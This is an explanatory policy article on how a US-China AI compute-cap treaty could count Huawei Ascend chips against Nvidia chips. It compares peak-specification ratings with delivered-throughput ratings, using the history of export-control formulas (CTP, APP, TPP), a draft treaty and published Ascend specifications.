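# Peak specifications or delivered throughput: how a compute treaty could equate Huawei Ascend and Nvidia chips

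## Two ways to say how many Ascend chips equal one Nvidia chip

A compute cap limits the total computing capacity that a party to an agreement may hold or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on AI policy have proposed capping both the United States and China to slow AI development in both countries at once. Companies need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can follow research.

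American companies run mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, while Chinese companies increasingly run Ascend processors, which Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes. A cap covering both would therefore need an exchange rate, the number of chips of one type that the agreement counts as equal to one chip of another type. Suppose the cap allows each side one million Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, or their equivalent in other hardware. China could then hold 1.5 million Ascend chips of a given model at an exchange rate of 1.5, or 3 million at a rate of 3. A negotiator who left the rate to a technical annex could therefore lose most of what they had gained in negotiating the cap.

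The rate could be based on peak performance or delivered throughput. Peak performance is the maximum number of arithmetic operations per second that a chip's circuits could perform, calculated from its design and independent of software. Delivered throughput is the useful work a chip does per second on a specified task with specified software. Every chip delivers less than its peak, and the gap is usually larger for a chip with weaker software, so the two measures can give quite different rates.

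### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The problem is still hypothetical, because no agreement between the United States and China caps compute. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to much narrower steps on AI, a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), which added that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The talks in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel did not cover export controls on chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent later expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing AI models, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but testing models is different from rating chips.

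Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting was warm but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Ng expected the leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

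Public argument about a mutual slowdown has gone much further than this. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that by early October the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower frontier development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a long explainer published under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, surveys ways for each country to check on the other and cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a better chance of cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks.

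Goldstein and Salib argue that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. If they are right, the exchange rate affects whether China would sign. A rate that overrated Ascend chips would keep China behind under a nominally equal cap.

### Computing a chip's peak

The arithmetic units on a chip work in step with a clock, so the peak follows from three design figures:

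peak performance = operations per cycle in each unit × number of units × clock frequency

Nvidia's H100 has 528 units for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. In one clock cycle, each unit completes 512 multiplications of 16-bit numbers and adds up the results. A multiplication and its addition count as two operations, so each unit performs 1,024 operations per cycle. The clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the number of units by the operations per cycle and the clock speed gives about 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), the peak that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists for the H100.

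Real programs do not reach this figure, because the units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. It is attractive for a treaty because nobody has to run anything to obtain it and it does not depend on software quality. US export controls already use total processing performance (TPP), a measure based on peak performance.

Peak does depend on conventions. The same circuits usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a peak means little without its number format. Vendors also often quote peaks "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. Nvidia's figure of 360,000 TFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips assumes sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, halves it and divides by 72 to get 2,500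 TFLOP/s per chip in a 16-bit format. A treaty could settle both points in a paragraph of definitions.

### Measuring what a chip delivers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the simplest measure of delivered throughput is tokens per chip per second. *HETHUB* (2024), which describes a system for training one model on a cluster of mixed chips, computes this by dividing the tokens in one training step by the number of chips and the seconds the step takes. If 512 chips process 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens in ten seconds, each chip handles about 819 tokens per second. The calculation does not use the chips' peak specifications.

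Engineers can use tokens per second to compare two chips only if both run the same model, because a larger model needs more computation per token. To compare chips running different models, they convert tokens into model FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a model's mathematics requires for a task, excluding recomputation and other overhead. Recomputation is common in training, where programs discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This keeps the chip busy without advancing the training.

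The usual estimate is 6 model FLOP per active parameter for each training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token (many recent models use only a fraction). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, when the token passes through the model, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 more. Inference, or running a finished model, requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

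This estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. Its cost grows with the length of the text, and whether it matters depends on the job. In the pretraining described by the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) the core attention operations made up about 2% of model FLOP, and the report ignores them. For the model of 8.03 billion parameters in *Format-Aware Fusion*, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, they come to more than a fifth. The count for that model is

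- 45.0 billion FLOP per token for the parameters, at 6 each, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers
- 12.9 billion for attention
- 57.9 billion in total

Suppose a GB200 trains this model at 15,000 tokens per second, a round number chosen for illustration. It delivers 15,000 × 57.9 billion, or about 869 trillion, model FLOP per second. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the model FLOP per second achieved divided by the peak performance of the chips used. Here, that is 869 TFLOP/s divided by the GB200's peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, or 34.7%. Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the PaLM language model, and it has become the standard measure of training efficiency.

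### Why MFU is not a measure of capacity

Rearranging the definition gives an identity that connects all three quantities:

delivered throughput = peak performance × MFU

It is true by definition. Anyone who knows a chip's peak, a published MFU and the count of model FLOP can use it to calculate the throughput.

A chip with a higher MFU can still deliver less throughput. A small chip that reaches 60% of a 100 TFLOP/s peak delivers 60 TFLOP/s, while a large one that reaches 30% of 1,000 delivers 300. *Format-Aware Fusion* measures tokens per second directly and calculates MFU from it, so the MFU also depends on which peak is used and how operations are counted. Dividing by the sparse peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s would have halved every MFU in the paper, even though the chips did the same work. Counting 6 operations per parameter per token for all 8.03 billion parameters, with no attention term, would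 lower the MFU in the example above from 34.7% to 28.9%.

When a chip does some of its work in 4-bit arithmetic, *Format-Aware Fusion* still divides by the 16-bit peak. The result is a fair measure of training progress, but it no longer shows the share of the chip's circuits in use and could in principle exceed 100%.

MFU can also fall for reasons unrelated to poor software. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that MFU drops when moving data from memory limits speed, even though the GPU may be busy the whole time. In *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), a compact model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the most tokens per second of several audio models served on a single H100, at an MFU of only 3.28%.

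Delivered throughput also depends on which periods are timed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 21% for steady-state pretraining and 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the system ran slowly while warming up after restarts. It also notes that delivered throughput depends on how fast training data reaches the chips, which MFU does not cover because it describes the model's execution. A treaty that used delivered throughput would have to specify whether to count the time lost to slow warm-ups and data delays.

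### Ascend, CANN and CUDA

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI processors, and the Ascend 950 is its flagship for 2026. Like Nvidia's GPUs, Ascend chips do most of their computation in units built to multiply matrices. Models run on these chips through a software stack of compilers, kernels (small programs for single operations, such as matrix multiplication), communication libraries and frameworks. Nvidia's stack, CUDA, has been in use since 2007, and most AI researchers learned on it. Huawei's stack, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), is newer, and fewer outside programmers have tuned it.

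A chip's peak specification depends only on its hardware, but its throughput also depends on the software it runs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that records the workload, software and hardware of each run separately, and reports that one well-tuned training framework could run up to three times slower than another on identical hardware. A treaty that rated the Ascend 950 by throughput would therefore be rating the chip together with a particular version of Huawei's CANN software, a particular framework and the settings the engineers chose.

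Throughput also depends on the task, and inference involves two. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. It handles many tokens at once, so each parameter fetched from memory is used in many calculations, and the main limit on speed is arithmetic. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active parameters again for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 16 billion bytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so with a single user it can produce at most about 209 tokens per second. That is about 3.3 trillion model FLOP per second, or a third of one percent of the chip's peak. Serving many users together lets them share each read, but memory bandwidth remains the main limit on decode. Two chips with the same peak but different memory bandwidth could therefore be equally fast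 in prefill and far from equal in decode. Throughput gives a separate exchange rate for each task, and a treaty would have to choose one or combine several.

Analysts often count in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. They usually calculate it from TPP, which makes it a peak-based exchange rate. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the Ascend 950 at about half an H100 and a seventh of Nvidia's B300. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia, and that Huawei's output of compute will be about 1/25 of Nvidia's. H100-equivalents calculated from TPP don't measure how far Huawei's software lets customers use the hardware, which Somala and Bye list among the things Huawei still plans to improve.

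### The dispute in its simplest form

Take two invented chips. Chip A has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s and mature software that reaches an MFU of 40%, so it delivers 400. Chip B has a peak of 800 and younger software that reaches 25%, so it delivers 200. By peak, 1.25 of chip B equal one of chip A. By throughput, it takes 2. The identity above shows how the two rates are related:

rate by throughput = rate by peak × (MFU of chip A ÷ MFU of chip B)

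Here, multiplying the ratio of peak specifications by the ratio of utilizations gives 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 Ascend chips per Nvidia chip. The two rules differ only by the utilization ratio, so they would agree if both chips reached the same MFU, however low.

If the treaty sets a cap equivalent to one million of chip A, the peak rule lets the owner of chip B hold 1.25 million chips, which deliver 250 million TFLOP/s against the other side's 400 million. Part of that owner's allowance is used up by performance that its software cannot yet extract. Its diplomats would call the treaty unequal, with some justification at the time of signing.

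The throughput rule allows 2 million of chip B, and the two sides deliver the same amount. But if the engineers behind chip B raise their MFU to 40% the following year, those 2 million chips deliver 640 million TFLOP/s with no chips added. The parties could agree to measure again at intervals, which would limit the discrepancy but give the owner of chip B a reason to score low on each test. Testing at an MFU of 20% instead of 25% would lower the chip's rating to 160, raise the exchange rate to 2.5, and allow another half a million chips. An understated rating is one below what the chip can do, and it lets the owner hold more chips under a cap. The owner knows the software best and would probably supply the version under test. An inspector could not distinguish immature software from deliberately slowed software by the speed of the run alone.

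## What export rules and draft treaties have counted since 1991

Governments rated different kinds of computers on a single scale long before anyone proposed a compute cap. The United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers that could help other countries design weapons or break codes, and their licensing officers needed one number for each machine. US officials have used three main formulas since 1991, and a draft AI treaty from 2025 uses the newest. Exporters calculate all three from a machine's design. One formula also corrects for how efficiently different kinds of machines run real programs, which makes it a precedent for a compromise between peak performance and delivered throughput.

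### Composite Theoretical Performance, 1991 to 2006

The first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), gave a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The computer chapter of the US control list, *Category 4*, contained the full calculation in its 2001 version. An exporter had to

1. take each arithmetic unit separately and find the rate at which it adds or multiplies
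2. multiply that rate by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length of the numbers in bits, and keep the highest result for any length the unit supports
3. add up the units, fastest first, counting every unit after the first at a reduced value

The factor in the second step was 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The third step counted the first unit in full. Further units counted at 0.75 each if they shared memory. If they had separate memories, they counted at 0.75 up to the 32nd, then at lower values down to 0.30 beyond the 256th, and slow links between them reduced these values further. Sixty-four identical processors with separate memories and fast links counted as 1 + (31 × 0.75) + (32 × 0.60), or 43.45 processors. These coefficients, which were the same for every manufacturer, roughly allowed for the work that large machines lose in communication.

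In *If You Like Pointless Exercises* (1991), a column in the trade newspaper Computerworld, Gordon Bell attacked the CTP formula before it came into use. He wrote that no machine could ever deliver the speed CTP implied, because the figure mixed logical, integer and floating-point operations with word lengths and data rates and had no physical meaning. A machine that was quick at logic on 16-bit data could rate as high as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Bell was chief scientist at Stardent Computer, a manufacturer in the industry that would have to do the paperwork.

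He thought the existing peak measure, the processor data rate, was acceptable because it was close to the speed that manufacturers advertised and people could verify it by experiment. He wanted to add one footnote requiring that the machine be able to reach the figure on a test program. For a new measure, he recommended one or two established benchmarks, chosen according to the use the government wanted to control. One candidate was Linpack, which times a computer solving systems of linear equations. Both measures now in dispute, peak specifications and delivered throughput, were therefore already under discussion in 1991, along with an intermediate option, a peak that someone has to demonstrate.

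The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, later drew the same distinction as Bell. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) said that a higher MTOPS figure indicated more raw performance but did not show how fast a given machine would run a given application.

The thresholds also quickly became outdated, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. Ten years later, sales to countries such as China needed one only above 190,000. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 2000 and 2001 the GAO, the think tank CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, all recommended dropping MTOPS. The GAO objected that it ignored the connections between and inside computers and the time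 needed to fetch data from memory. Defenders replied that an imperfect common standard was better than none.

CTP also misjudged how machines compared with one another, which is a more serious fault for anyone designing an exchange rate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, concluded that the formula overstated the scientific capability of systems with cheap mass-market processors by up to a factor of two. Manufacturers had added circuits for short numbers to these processors, mainly for multimedia, and the formula counted them. A processor that did two 32-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, a third more than its 64-bit speed justified. CTP arguably understated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and which mattered most for national security.

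### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, agreed to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted APP in April 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued instructions for exporters in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). One reason for the change was that calculating CTP sometimes required proprietary details of a computer's design, and even with those details, experts had trouble agreeing on the right value.

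APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero.

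The guide uses two supercomputers from the American manufacturer Cray as worked examples. The X1E used vector processors, and the XT3 used ordinary Opteron processors from AMD.

| | Cray X1E | Cray XT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock (billion cycles per second) | 1.13 | 2.6 |
| 64-bit operations per cycle | 16 | 2 |
| Peak per processor (billion operations per second) | 18.08 | 5.2 |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
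| APP per processor (WT) | 0.0163 | 0.00156 |
| APP of 1,024 processors (WT) | 16.6 | 1.6 |

The main control level was 0.75 WT. An X1E passed it with 47 processors, and an XT3 with 481.

By these figures, one X1E processor equals about 3.5 Opterons on peak performance alone and about 10.4 on APP. The second exchange rate is exactly three times the first because three is the ratio of the weights. The ratio of utilizations played the same role in the comparison of chips A and B above.

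The weights came from measurements. In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy assessed government needs and benchmark tests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials then chose 0.9 for vector processors after analysing important applications and results on High Performance Linpack, a version of Bell's benchmark for large machines. They chose 0.3 for other machines, which varied widely in efficiency. The Bureau called this figure a rough approximation of their performance relative to vector machines over a representative range of applications.

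APP therefore combines a peak figure with a single correction for each class of processors, based on the efficiency officials had observed in that class. Exporters didn't have to test their machines. A manufacturer couldn't change its rating by improving its software or by deliberately running its machines badly. This removes most of the incentive problem described above, although a country could still try to look inefficient while officials were collecting the data for the weights.

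Giving every machine in a class the same weight loses accuracy within the class. Every non-vector machine got 0.3, whether it usually reached 10% of its peak or 60%. The boundary between classes also mattered a lot, because being classed as a vector processor tripled a processor's rating. The drafters defined the boundary by hardware features, which an inspector can check. A vector processor needed built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight registers (small stores for numbers in use) of 64 elements each. The multimedia circuits in ordinary processors did not meet this definition. A treaty could in principle give Ascend chips their own class and weight.

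Under a cap on total computing capacity, APP's rule for clusters would exempt most of what the parties wanted to count. All the processors in an XT3 counted because Cray had linked them with its own fast network, but in a cluster linked by Ethernet or another standard network, only the fastest single server counted. So 4,096 Opteron processors rated 6.39 WT in an XT3 and 0.00624 WT, about a thousandth as much, in an Ethernet cluster of four-processor servers. The rule made sense for export control because Chinese institutions had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and American licensing could not undo that.

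### Four requirements for a rating

In the guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security laid down four requirements for any rating used to control computer exports. It must be

- easy to complete
- independent of software
- open to government audit
- a single number for each computer

Several smaller rules followed from them and made APP easy to audit and hard to understate. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published product literature. If a manufacturer's manual or brochure claimed that a computer could perform operations simultaneously, the exporter had to assume that it could. For a computer with several operating modes, the exporter had to use the mode with the highest rating.

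Delivered throughput fails the second requirement by definition and meets the fourth only for an agreed task or mix of tasks. APP did not quite meet the second requirement either, because its weights were based on measurements of real programs running on the software of the time. Computers based on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after purchase, were also an exception. These chips have no fixed number of arithmetic units, so the Bureau expected the computers' ratings to depend on the manufacturer's experience in compiling programs for them, and accepted that rating them might require proprietary information.

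The Bureau acknowledged that better compilers and software tuning can sometimes double an application's performance, and that no simple metric could account for this without benchmarking. It aimed instead for reasonable accuracy and fairness. An error of that size was tolerable in export licensing because a machine only had to fall on the right side of a threshold that officials moved every few years. Under a treaty cap on compute, the same error could double the number of chips that one side may hold.

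From 1999 onwards, proposals for replacing CTP ranged from counting processors to making the formula more accurate by including memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of the connections between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them because each either raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data than CTP did. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported that when the GAO looked into even the simplest proposal, counting processors, it found that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.

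Another rule covered computers that could become faster after the sale. Some manufacturers shipped machines with part of their speed locked and released it for an extra fee. As long as only the manufacturer or its agent could do this, exporters rated the machine as shipped and recalculated if the manufacturer later unlocked more. The GAO had earlier described a stricter option, which was to review every machine at the highest performance it could reach, since buyers could expand some machines without the vendor's help or even knowledge. When the GAO asked government agencies whether countries of concern had done this in violation of the rules, the agencies had no evidence of it.

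A compute treaty would need the stricter option. The as-shipped rule relied on a manufacturer that answered to the government imposing the controls and had little reason to help the buyer evade them. Under a treaty cap, Huawei could unlock its own chips, and the cap would limit its own country's total. Nvidia would be in the same position in the United States. Either company could ship chips with some units switched off, have them rated at the lower speed, and switch the units on after installation. The rating would therefore have to cover every unit that the owner could ever switch on, which an inspector can learn only from the hardware.

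### Total processing performance

For AI chips the United States has gone back to a peak figure without weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls of the previous year, partly to simplify the calculations that exporters had to make, and uses total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

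Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies. MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add pairs the chip can perform per second, without sparsity, and the 2 counts each pair as two operations. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. One threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, about 30% of the H100's TPP. It appears in a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

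TPP multiplies by the full bit length, so it doesn't overrate operations on short numbers as CTP did. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations has the same TPP in both formats, while CTP's adjustment would have rated it two thirds higher for the 8-bit work. But TPP has no equivalent of APP's weights or of CTP's reduced values for large groups of processors. APP still applies to general-purpose computers, and the 2023 rule retains thresholds in weighted teraflops.

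At first the government took these figures largely from documents. To use a licence exception that requires advance notice, exporters had to state a chip's TPP and its performance density, which relates TPP to chip area. They also had to attach a data sheet or other evidence of what the chip was designed for and how it was marketed, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

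The rule of January 2026 on sales to China went further in two respects. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider a licence case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has

- a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 billion bytes per second

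Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions. The Bureau had begun to limit memory bandwidth separately, twenty years after declining to put it into its formula. With separate limits, the Bureau doesn't have to decide how many bytes per second are worth one operation per second. The bandwidth limit also covers a gap in TPP, which doesn't count memory speed, even for a chip like Nvidia's H20, which has fast memory but a low TPP. But separate limits can only determine whether a chip passes. An exchange rate needs a single number, so a treaty that counted memory would have to set a ratio between bandwidth and operations.

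The other new requirement is that an independent US-headquartered laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. It checks for understated ratings by confirming that the figures are at or below those in the licence application. Exporters must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. Much like Bell's 1991 footnote, the rule relies on a design figure that somebody else checks, and does not require measuring how fast the chips run an AI model. The laboratory also tests chips that are on American soil and held by a company that wants the licence, advantages that an American inspector of Ascend chips in China would not have.

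Under the January rule, the total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calculated that if Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, China could buy up to 850,000. This cap avoids the problem of converting between different chips, however, because it compares shipments of the same chip, so half the TPP is half the number of chips.

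CNAS did need an exchange rate when it compared these sales with Huawei's own production, and it used TPP. It averaged two forecasts for 2026:

- 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, from the research firm SemiAnalysis
- 600,000 of the 910C and 100,000 of a planned 910D, from Bloomberg

CNAS assumed that a 910D would match an H100 and calculated a total equivalent to 390,000 H200s. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so CNAS implicitly counted one 910C as about 0.76 of an H200, or roughly 1.3 910Cs per H200. Both production forecasts predate the CNAS analysis, published in January 2026, and are well below the later estimate by Somala and Bye.

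### The draft agreement from MIRI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans, use TPP in a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs and monitor large groups of AI chips. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or a TPP of 15,824. Any set of connected chips above 16 H100-equivalents would be a "covered chip cluster" and would have to be in a monitored facility.

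The definition calculates a cluster's "aggregate effective computing capacity" by adding up the TPP of its chips, so 16 H100s have a capacity of 16 × 15,824, or 253,184. It makes no deduction for losses from software or communication between chips, whereas even CTP would have counted sixteen identical processors as only 12.25 processors. The word "effective" doesn't change the calculation, but it suggests delivered throughput, so the owner of 20 H100s with poor software might argue that their effective capacity was below the limit. Negotiators who want a peak-based rule would do better to leave the word out.

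Scher and colleagues consider the speed of operations the most relevant property of a chip and think that others, such as fast memory, matter less overall. Still, they add a second trigger, a total memory of 1,280 billion bytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small clusters. Eight chips with the TPP of an H100 and twice its memory would reach this limit. Like the January rule, the draft keeps memory outside the formula. A web version of the text, *Article II*, has no memory trigger and rounds the H100's speed to 990 TFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 15,840. Neither version uses measured performance.

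Ascend chips are counted in the same unit. Scher and colleagues list the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system with 384 Ascend chips, among their examples of covered clusters. At the rate implied by the CNAS figures, it would count as about 290 H100-equivalents, and no plausible adjustment for software could bring it below the threshold of 16. With a threshold this low, the choice between peak specifications and delivered throughput hardly matters for large systems.

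Peak performance also suits the threshold's purpose. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and its limit on unmonitored clusters is meant to make such a run impractically slow. The draft counts operations in the format the chip uses if that gives the higher total, and an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Sixteen H100s would need about one year at their full 8-bit peak, or two and a half years at 40% of it. No software can push a chip past its peak, so one year is a lower bound that the parties can rely on without knowing what software is in use. By contrast, Scher and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak when estimating the cost of training runs, because a cost estimate has to reflect what chips normally deliver.

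A cap on each country's total capacity is closer to the second case. If the cap is meant to keep the two sides level, an upper bound on each side's capacity is not enough, because one side may come much closer to its bound than the other. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study. The H100-equivalent would need that study most if negotiators borrowed it from the monitoring rule to divide a cap between Nvidia and Ascend chips.

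## Specifications, teardowns and microbenchmarks: finding an Ascend chip's peak

A treaty that counted in H100-equivalents would need a peak throughput for every Ascend model. That peak depends on operations per cycle, the number of units and clock frequency, but Huawei publishes only some of these figures. Analysts fill the gaps by dividing published totals for whole systems by the number of chips, opening chips up, or running small test programs on them. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, published and inferred peaks agree to within about 6%. The newer Ascend 950 is harder to rate because Huawei sells chips of different speeds under that name.

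### What Huawei has published

The 910B first appeared in Huawei's documents in 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reconstructed its peak from technical documents for the chip and for more than 20 server products. It used the formula

peak in TFLOP/s = 8,704 × active cores × clock in GHz ÷ 1,000

where 8,704 is the number of 16-bit operations each core performs per cycle. There were at least four models, 910B1 to 910B4, with 20 to 25 active cores and peaks from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s.

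The calculation also exposed a mistake in Huawei's documents. They listed the same number of cores and the same 1.65 GHz clock for the 910B3 and the 910B4, but a peak of 313 for the 910B3 and 280 for the 910B4. The formula gives 313 at 1.8 GHz, so CSET concluded that the clock listed for the 910B3 was wrong. A treaty could require all three design figures as well as the peak, so that anyone could check that the product of the three equals the peak.

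Huawei had also changed how it calculated peak throughput. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and one or more vector units, which work on lists of numbers. Huawei counted only the matrix units for the original 910 of 2019, which gave its best model 320 TFLOP/s. For the 910B it counted both and advertised 400 TFLOP/s. CSET calculated that the older chip would have reached 340 TFLOP/s by the newer method, so a quarter of the advertised gain came from the change in counting.

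In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) initially promised round figures for the Ascend 950 of 1,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit formats and 2,000 TFLOP/s in a 4-bit format. The 950PR, for prefill, and the 950DT, for decode and training, use the same compute die. They differ mainly in memory, which delivers up to 1.6 trillion bytes per second on the 950PR and 4 trillion on the 950DT.

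Huawei later gave more detail in a white paper on the chip's architecture. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, summarises the versions it lists:

| Active cores | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 |
| 32 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 |
| 28 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 |

Only the 36-core version reaches the speeds in the keynote, and several products use slower versions. Huawei lists 6,430 TFLOP/s in 8-bit formats for the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, or 804 per chip, which matches the 28-core version. For a 64-chip cabinet in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, it lists 58,800 TFLOP/s, or 919 per chip, which matches 32 cores. Both product pages list the chip as a 950DT without a core count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), the Atlas 350, a card with a 950PR, reaches 1,560 TFLOP/s in 4-bit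 arithmetic, about a fifth below the keynote figure.

These are all sales figures. Huawei and Nvidia benefit from publishing high figures when they sell chips, but under a compute cap they would benefit from low ones. Negotiators could hold the companies to the figures they have already published, much as the APP rules held exporters to the figures in their brochures, but this would work only for chips launched before anyone expected a treaty.

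### Binning

In most production runs, some dies have defective cores, and others work only at lower speeds or draw too much power. Manufacturers therefore bin the chips, which means they sort them by what works, switch off the bad cores and sell them as different versions. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) report that Huawei bins both compute and memory, whereas Nvidia bins only compute. Huawei generally pairs weaker memory with weaker compute.

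The practice of using one product name for chips of different speeds goes back to the first Ascend 910. A server datasheet from CMC (2021) lists a machine with eight 910s at 2,560, 2,240 or 2,000 TFLOP/s, which is 320, 280 or 250 TFLOP/s per chip.

A treaty that assigns one rating to each product name can therefore misrate a particular chip. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, as many as 1.91 of the 36-core Ascend 950s or 2.46 of the 28-core ones. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, China could hold 2.46 million of the 28-core chips if inspectors rated them correctly. If the treaty rated every 950 as a 36-core chip, China could hold only 1.91 million, over half a million fewer.

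Rating each version separately would fix this, provided nobody can switch the inactive cores back on. A defective core will never work, but Huawei might also switch off good cores to fill orders for a slower version. The published peaks do not show whether a missing core is broken, permanently disconnected or just turned off.

### Dividing a system total

For the 910C, Xu's keynote gave a total for a whole machine, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which is the hardware behind the CloudMatrix 384 cloud service. He put it at up to 384 chips and up to 300,000 TFLOP/s but did not specify the number format. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe the TFLOP/s figure as dense 16-bit performance, meaning without sparsity. Dividing it by 384 gives 781 TFLOP/s per chip.

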